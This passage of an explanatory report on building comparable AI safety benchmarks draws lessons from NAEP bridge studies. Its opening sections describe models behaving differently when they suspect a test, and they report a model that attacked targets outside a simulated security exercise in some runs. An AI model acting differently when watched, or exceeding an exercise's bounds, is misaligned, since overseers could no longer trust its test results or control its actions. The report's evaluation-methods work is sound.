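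Steering may change more than awareness, so these figures don't measure the effect of awareness exactly. Donnelly and colleagues cite contrasting work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on models' answers. But removing the remarks may leave the awareness in place. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write code in a particular style more often in tests. After they eliminated every detectable remark, the gap between tests and real use was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 points in another. Because these models were trained to behave differently in tests, the results show that such gaps are possible, but not how common they are.

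Bad results, like good ones, are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In AISI's simulated security exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention internet access. Its reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be simulated. OpenAI reports that AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets aren't real, the result is much weaker evidence of danger in real use.

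One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn, while another AI model imitated the responses of the software tools. Astra's turns contained 53 per cent fewer serious violations than Sol's. Excluding every task in which either model mentioned being tested increased the reduction to 57 per cent, so those tasks don't explain the improvement, though it could still come from a model recognising the test without saying so.

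A judge model did only slightly better than chance at telling Astra's simulated runs from real ones. When asked which of two runs was real, it picked the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Adding background detail may not lower these rates, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Companies also have different users and records, so one company's simulation can't easily serve as a common test.

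Testers could instead use steering to make a model behave as if it were in real use. Hua and colleagues (2026) did this successfully in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, using a model trained to behave differently in tests. But steering requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers seldom have. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they now need it. A steered model is also not quite the system people use.

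### Safety scores that follow ability

A model may do better on a safety test simply because it knows more or reasons better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word in their title for the practice of presenting such gains as progress in safety. They combined 12 ability benchmarks into a capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests matched their ranking by capability. A positive correlation means that more capable models got safer scores:

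| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

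Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. More capable models therefore scored better on some kinds of safety and worse on others, and an average of the tests could rise or fall depending on which tests it included.

The scoring formula alone can make a safety score correlate with accuracy. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A model that is 95 per cent sure of every answer and right 95 per cent of the time scores 0.05. One that is 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24, about five times worse, although both are perfectly calibrated. In the study, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy,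 while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20 on the same benchmark.

A safety gain can be real even when safety scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods because it knows more is safer in that respect. The models in the study ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to raise correlations, so the link may be weaker among today's leading models.

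Later evidence supports the finding that resistance to attack is largely separate from ability. AISI attributed 10 per cent of the variation to capability, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3 in size, close to what Ren and colleagues found for jailbreaks. But *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger internal signs of test awareness in larger models, across 15 models from four families. If larger models also behave better when they recognise a test, their scores will improve with size even if their behaviour in real use doesn't.

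Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report how strongly its scores correlate with capability. Testers can also compare only models of similar ability, much as armour engineers divide by weight to compare materials. This helps a researcher find out whether a training method works. But a hospital choosing a chatbot needs the unadjusted score, because its patients benefit from correct answers regardless of why the model gives them.

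### Which effects can change a ranking

If two model families have true violation rates of 6 and 8 per cent, a test flaw that halves both measured rates gives 3 and 4 per cent, and the safer family still ranks first. If the flaw halves only the second family's rate, the results are 6 and 4 per cent, and the less safe family ranks first.

Saturation is closer to the first case. It brings the scores of all the leading models close together without favouring any family. Clearly unsafe models still score worse, but the order of the leading models becomes largely a matter of chance. Rising ability also preserves the ranking if it affects safety scores in the same way in every family. Ren and colleagues pooled their models, so their correlations don't show whether it does. If family X is more capable than family Y, X may score higher on a test like TruthfulQA without better safety training.

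Contamination can reverse a ranking because developers train on different data, and only some of them may have included the test. A tester at least knows that a contaminated score is probably too favourable. Evaluation awareness is harder still to correct for, because the direction of the error can differ between models, as the results for QwQ and Qwen3 suggest. A correction that worked for one could make the other's score less accurate.

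## What would a lasting yardstick for AI safety need?

A safety test that never changes becomes outdated, but changing it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. NAEP, the federal survey of American pupils, faced this problem long before AI testers did, and it kept some of its trends going for more than forty years. It ran an old test beside a newer one, and when it made an important change to a test, it usually gave the old and new versions to comparable groups of pupils at the same time.

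### An old test beside a changing one

In 1984 a new contractor changed NAEP so much that its results might not have been comparable with earlier ones. NAEP therefore split in two, as Haertel describes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016). The redesigned test became main NAEP. A smaller one, the Long-Term Trend assessment, kept the old procedures, including playing tape recordings of the questions so that all pupils worked at the same pace.

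NAEP's objectives in 1970 included calculating with a slide rule and using a library card catalogue. Main NAEP, unlike the trend test, could drop such outdated material and add scientific calculators and longer written answers. But its content changed so much around 1990 that it needed new scales, so its trends go back only to 1990 in mathematics and 1992 in reading. The trend test still allowed comparisons with the early 1970s.

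NAEP warns against comparing scores from the two tests directly, because the questions differ and one test selects pupils by age, the other by school grade. Researchers can still compare the trends. According to AIR's *NAEP Trends*, the two tests showed very similar rates of progress between 1990 and 2009. The only clear differences were in elementary and middle school mathematics, where main NAEP scores rose faster.

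A similar pair of tests would be useful in AI. If scores rose on the old safety test but not on the current one, developers might have fixed only the problems the old test covers.

Even a frozen test doesn't last for ever. NAEP's governing board dropped the science trend in 2004 because much of the content was seriously out of date and it was unclear how to write comparable replacements. The same year, NAEP updated the reading and mathematics trend tests, ending the tape recordings and removing "I don't know" from the answer choices. It tested some pupils under the old procedures and others under the new. The results differed by only a few points, and the trends continued.

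### From paper to tablets

This kind of double testing is called a bridge study. If two comparable groups take the old and new versions at the same time, any difference beyond chance must come from the change of version.

NAEP's largest recent change was the move from paper to tablets, which began in 2017 with fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics and reading. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, expected the move to affect scores. In a letter to Louisiana, NCES (2018) explained that paper and digital scores would not be comparable without proper linking.

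NAEP gave the tablet version to most pupils and the complete 2015 paper version to a random sample, in the same schools where possible. It then linked the results in two steps. First, it used the questions that the 2015 and 2017 paper tests had in common to put the 2017 paper results on the old scale. Second, it matched the tablet results to the paper results, relying on the two groups being equally able. Shared questions would not have worked for this step, because the same question can be harder on a screen.

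Twelfth-grade pupils followed in 2019, scoring 41.1 per cent on the adapted mathematics questions on tablets and 43.7 per cent on paper. In reading, they scored 57.2 per cent on tablets and 59.1 per cent on paper. NAEP adjusted the tablet scores so that their average and spread matched those of the paper scores, then checked whether the adjustment worked for 13 groups of pupils in each subject.

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant by NAEP's test. The gap for English learners in reading was 4.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1. Among 26 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one gap of more than two standard errors, so this is weak evidence of a problem for English learners. It also shows how hard it is to rule out a problem for a small group.

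*Digital Assessment Mode Effects in K-12* covers about 930,000 pupils and 1,385 questions. Pupils generally did worse on screens, especially in the lower grades, and the largest effect was in fourth-grade reading. After correction for the overall effect, the differences between groups of pupils are small and mostly not significant. One conversion could therefore work for nearly everyone who took a particular test, but a conversion taken from another subject or grade would have been wrong.

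Chalkbeat reported in *Did computer testing muddle this year's NAEP results?* that one state education chief questioned the 2017 comparisons and asked outside researchers to look into them.

An attempt to bridge two versions of a test can also fail. Eighth-graders took a writing test on laptops in 2011. In 2017, one group took it on tablets and a comparison group used laptops. The tablet group did worse than both laptop groups. NCES's *2017 Writing* explains that the agency could not tell whether the device alone was responsible or pupils' writing had also changed, so it called for further investigation.

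When NAEP changed devices again in 2024, it planned for the possibility that scores from the old and new devices would not be comparable. Donoghue and Xu, in *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading*, describe how twelfth-graders used either the old tablets or new Chromebooks, in a ratio of 13 to 12. With that many pupils on the old tablets, NAEP could have continued the trend from their results alone. Average scores on the two devices differed by only 0.4 points in mathematics and 0.5 in reading, with standard errors of 0.6 and 0.7.

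### A bridge between two AI safety tests

Bridging two versions of a test is in one respect easier with AI models than with pupils. A pupil who takes both versions may get tired or remember the questions, which is one reason to use two groups. A stored model can take both and start afresh each time. But a survey like NAEP has thousands of pupils, whereas AI testers have only a few model families.

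Take ten models, five from family X and five from family Y. All ten take the old and new versions of a safety test, on which 100 is the best possible score. The table shows each family's average in two invented cases:

| | Old test | New test | Shift | New score after one conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** Family X | 80 | 75 | −5 | 80 |
| **Case 1:** Family Y | 80 | 75 | −5 | 80 |
| **Case 2:** Family X | 80 | 78 | −2 | 83.5 |
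| **Case 2:** Family Y | 80 | 71 | −9 | 76.5 |

In the first case, both families lose 5 points. The new test is simply harder, and adding 5 points to a new score converts it to the old scale.

In the second case, X loses 2 points and Y loses 9. The average loss is 5.5 points, but adding 5.5 to every new score makes X look 3.5 points too safe and Y 3.5 points too dangerous. Two families that scored the same on the old test are now 7 points apart.

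Adding 2 points for X and 9 for Y would make the families equal again, but it assumes the old test was right. Y's developer may have trained its models on the old questions, in which case the correction would hide a real weakness that the new test revealed. Separate conversions also can't be applied to a model from a third family. Unless the tester can find out why the two families' scores fell by different amounts, it is better to publish the new scores without converting them.

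The tester also has to check that the shift is the same for weak and strong models within each family. A tester who uses five models that all score between 78 and 82 can't tell whether the score of a model at 40 would shift by the same amount.

### How error builds up

Each bridge has some error, because it depends on a limited number of models and test questions. If the links are independent and have the same standard error, the error of the whole chain is:

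standard error of the chain = standard error of one link × √(number of links)

If each link has a standard error of 2 points, ten links have a combined standard error of 2 × √10, or about 6.3 points. The usual 95 per cent margin is then about 12 points either way. If one system scores 70 on the first version and another scores 80 after conversion from the eleventh, error in the conversion alone could account for the difference. A test that changed every six months would reach its tenth link in five years.

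The formula covers only random errors, which partly cancel. Errors in the same direction add up, so if every link made new systems look half a point too safe, the error after ten links would be 5 points.

The best protection is to use fewer links. If the first reference models could take the eleventh version of the test, a single link with an error of 2 points could replace all ten. But an old model may fail almost everything on a much harder test, and a score near zero is of little use for linking. If each reference model stayed useful for five years and the test changed every year, two links could cover ten years, with a combined error of about 2.8 points.

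Linking error matters only for comparisons between versions. Two systems tested on the same version don't need a conversion, so they can be compared more precisely with each other than with a system tested on a different version ten years earlier. NAEP adds linking error to its other errors when it reports certain trends, and an AI standard should do the same. If the test has a standard error of 1.5 points and the link has a standard error of 2 points, the converted score has a standard error of √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points.

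### A workable design

Like NAEP, an AI safety standard could run a fixed test to measure trends alongside a current test that changes with the threats. The standard would need six parts.

**A lasting yardstick would need a precise definition of the property and the threat.** "Resists misuse" is too vague to compare. A usable definition might be the share of requests for help with fraud that a complete system, with its filters on, still refuses after an attacker has tried each one ten times. The definition also has to include how judges recognise a failure. Otherwise, two laboratories could measure different things under one name, or the meaning of the score could change over the years.

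**Archived reference models.** The archive has to hold the software and settings as well as the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of ten government members, warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities when hosted by different companies. It advises testers to record the model's version and host, the exact version of the test code, and the prompts and settings. NAEP took similar care in 2017, when it brought its own tablets and network into schools.

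Keeping the reference models unchanged prevents the reference from shifting, as it can with AILuminate's grades. It also helps show whether the test has changed, because if an unchanged model gets a different score, the cause must be the test, the judge, the software or chance. Downloadable models are the easiest to archive. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer would have to deposit a copy, including its filters, or promise to keep it running.

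A lasting yardstick would need hidden anchor items, which connect one version of the test to the next. Keeping them secret protects against developers training on them. In NAEP's early years, officials released roughly half of the questions after an assessment and reused the others. They never reused the released questions, so the stock of old secret ones shrank. An AI standard would have to keep adding new anchors while the old ones still worked.

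Anchors need regular checks, even if nobody has leaked them. In 1994, three of the 195 reading questions in NAEP's trend test appeared to work differently than before, and NAEP treated them as new. A question's position can also affect results. Moving questions around in the test booklets largely caused the false losses in NAEP's 1986 reading results. An AI agent working through a long series of tasks may also respond differently to a task if an earlier one changes.

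The standard would need **a fixed budget of attack effort**, which might allow every system 100 tries per request, $1,000 of computing and 40 hours of a specialist's time. This protects against testers making a system look safe by attacking it half-heartedly. Better tools let attackers do more in each hour, so the trend test would use an archived set of attacks, kept secret like the anchor items, while the current test would use the best attacks available within the budget.

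Suppose a developer's systems improve from 70 to 90 against the archived attacks but stay at 60 against the current ones. The developer has made real progress against the old attacks, but attackers have kept up, so either score alone would be misleading.

**A lasting yardstick would need repeated runs with stated error.** According to the Network's guidance, a model's answers vary somewhat even at the least random setting. Repeated runs help avoid mistaking luck for a difference in safety. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published statistical methods that often estimate this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and demonstrated them on 22 models and three benchmarks.

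**A rule for declaring scores not comparable.** Writing this rule before results are out protects it from pressure by people with a stake in accepting or rejecting a conversion. NAEP has given up comparisons when it had to. It published no reading results for 1986, and in 2005 it ended its twelfth-grade mathematics trend and began a new one.

The rule should require evidence that families shift by similar amounts, as vaccine laboratories require evidence that their curves are close. For example, a tester might convert scores only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two families' average shifts lies entirely within 3 points of zero. With five models per family, and a standard deviation of 2 points among the shifts in each family, the interval extends about 2.9 points either side of the observed difference. Two families would then pass only if their observed average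 shifts were almost identical, so a rule this strict requires more than ten models. The real uncertainty is larger because models in the same family resemble each other.

### One score or a rating for each threat

NAEP began without a single number, and its history is a good argument for having one. Its founders planned to publish individual questions with the share of people who answered each correctly, much like an opinion poll. Readers struggled to take in results for hundreds of questions, and the changing set of questions made comparisons over time difficult. Lee Cronbach, one of the planners, recalled that the scheme "collapsed of its own weight" and that nobody took it seriously. NAEP introduced scores in its 1984 redesign.

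Buyers, lawmakers and the public have the same difficulty with AI. A school choosing a chatbot can't weigh up 50 separate results for each product. Lawmakers who want to set a minimum need a measure to apply it to, and voters can follow one trend more easily than 50.

But a single score requires an exchange rate between harms. Averaging a test on fraud with one on biological weapons means that a gain of 5 points on the first makes up for a loss of 5 points on the second. Few people would accept that rate if they saw it written down. The average also rewards developers for working on whichever threat is cheapest to fix. In this invented example, two systems have the same average:

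| Threat | Pass level | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 95 | 82 |
| Hacking | 80 | 93 | 84 |
| Biological weapons | 90 | 70 | 92 |
| **Average** | | **86** | **86** |

System B passes every level, while A fails badly on the most dangerous threat. A buyer who saw only the average would consider them equally safe.

The table is the better basis for a safety standard, and it can still produce a simple result. A system would pass overall only if it reached the pass level for every threat relevant to its use, much as NATO's STANAG 4569 sets protection levels for vehicles. The Network's guidance supports this in principle, since it suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. The measured scores should appear beside the pass levels to show the margin.

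A table also has drawbacks. Each threat needs its own anchor items and bridge, because a new version might change the fraud scores by 2 points and the hacking scores by 9. Adding threats also makes a system more likely to fail by chance. A system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests has an 86 per cent chance of passing all three. With ten tests, the figure falls to 60 per cent. A standard with five or six broad threats would probably be more useful than one with 50 narrow ones.

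### What official standards ask for

Official guidance on comparability is most developed for tests of capability. The International Network, which includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued its first guidance on best practice in July, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises testers always to use the same scoring criteria and judges for every model.

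It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another. Depending on the purpose of the test, a tester has to choose between using identical prompts to make the procedure equal and adapting prompts to each model to try to make the effort equal.

The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how models tend to behave, which are much of what a safety standard would measure.

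NIST has several projects under way:

- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, and the Network built on it. The draft is meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible.
- A testing programme launched in July gives models data that their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This is close to a set of hidden anchor items, but Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. It doesn't fill the gap in testing resistance to misuse.
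- A draft from August takes a different approach and helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, as ANSI (2026) explains. That may suit a hospital or a bank better than a common test would, but two organisations could follow the method properly and still get scores that nobody can compare.
- The newest draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment until 22 February, is about uplift, the extent to which AI improves a person's ability to do something. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. Uplift studies compare people who use AI with people who have, for example, only an internet search. Search is therefore a kind of reference unit, though one that is itself changing.

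The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible, to support their own conclusions and to reflect conditions outside the test. Two developers could meet all three requirements with different tests, so meeting them would not by itself make their scores comparable. MLCommons has the clearest rule, allowing official comparisons of AILuminate results only within the same benchmark, version and language.

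The newest American commitments concern companies' internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The controls should monitor whether models access "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

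Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that these pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Stan lists no commitment to a common test or scale, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different minimums. The auditors could still help if they agreed to use the same test.

The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing leading models, finalised in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework makes results comparable. Buyers have no reason to trust a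 result if the method behind it is secret, although keeping the test questions secret is useful.

### Who could maintain it

Whoever maintained the standard would have to keep secrets, test every major developer's systems and publish results even when the developers disliked them. They would also need money for routine work that gets little attention, such as running old models and replacing worn-out anchor items.

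No existing body is an obvious fit. NIST has experience with reference standards and blind testing, and AISI has specialists who can attack the strongest systems. MLCommons already runs a graded benchmark with hidden prompts, but it is an industry consortium, so it would be judging its own industry's products. Governments and companies can also share the work. In October, Scale AI published a benchmark of chemistry risks it had made with NIST's AI centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

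In NAEP, an independent board sets policy, a statistical agency oversees the tests, and contractors do much of the technical work. AI safety testing could divide the work in a similar way. The International Network could set the definitions and the comparability rule, national institutes could hold the archives and hidden test items, and accredited laboratories could run the tests. No laboratory should be able to change the standard for a client, and developers should not choose which results to publish.

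Even a legal duty may not keep such a standard running on time. A 2002 law requires NAEP to continue its long-term trends in reading and mathematics, yet by 2016 budget pressure had delayed the next round to 2020 and then to 2024, twelve years after the last. Schools change slowly enough for a trend to survive that gap, but an AI standard probably would not, because after twelve years the archived models might be too weak to link the old test to the new one.
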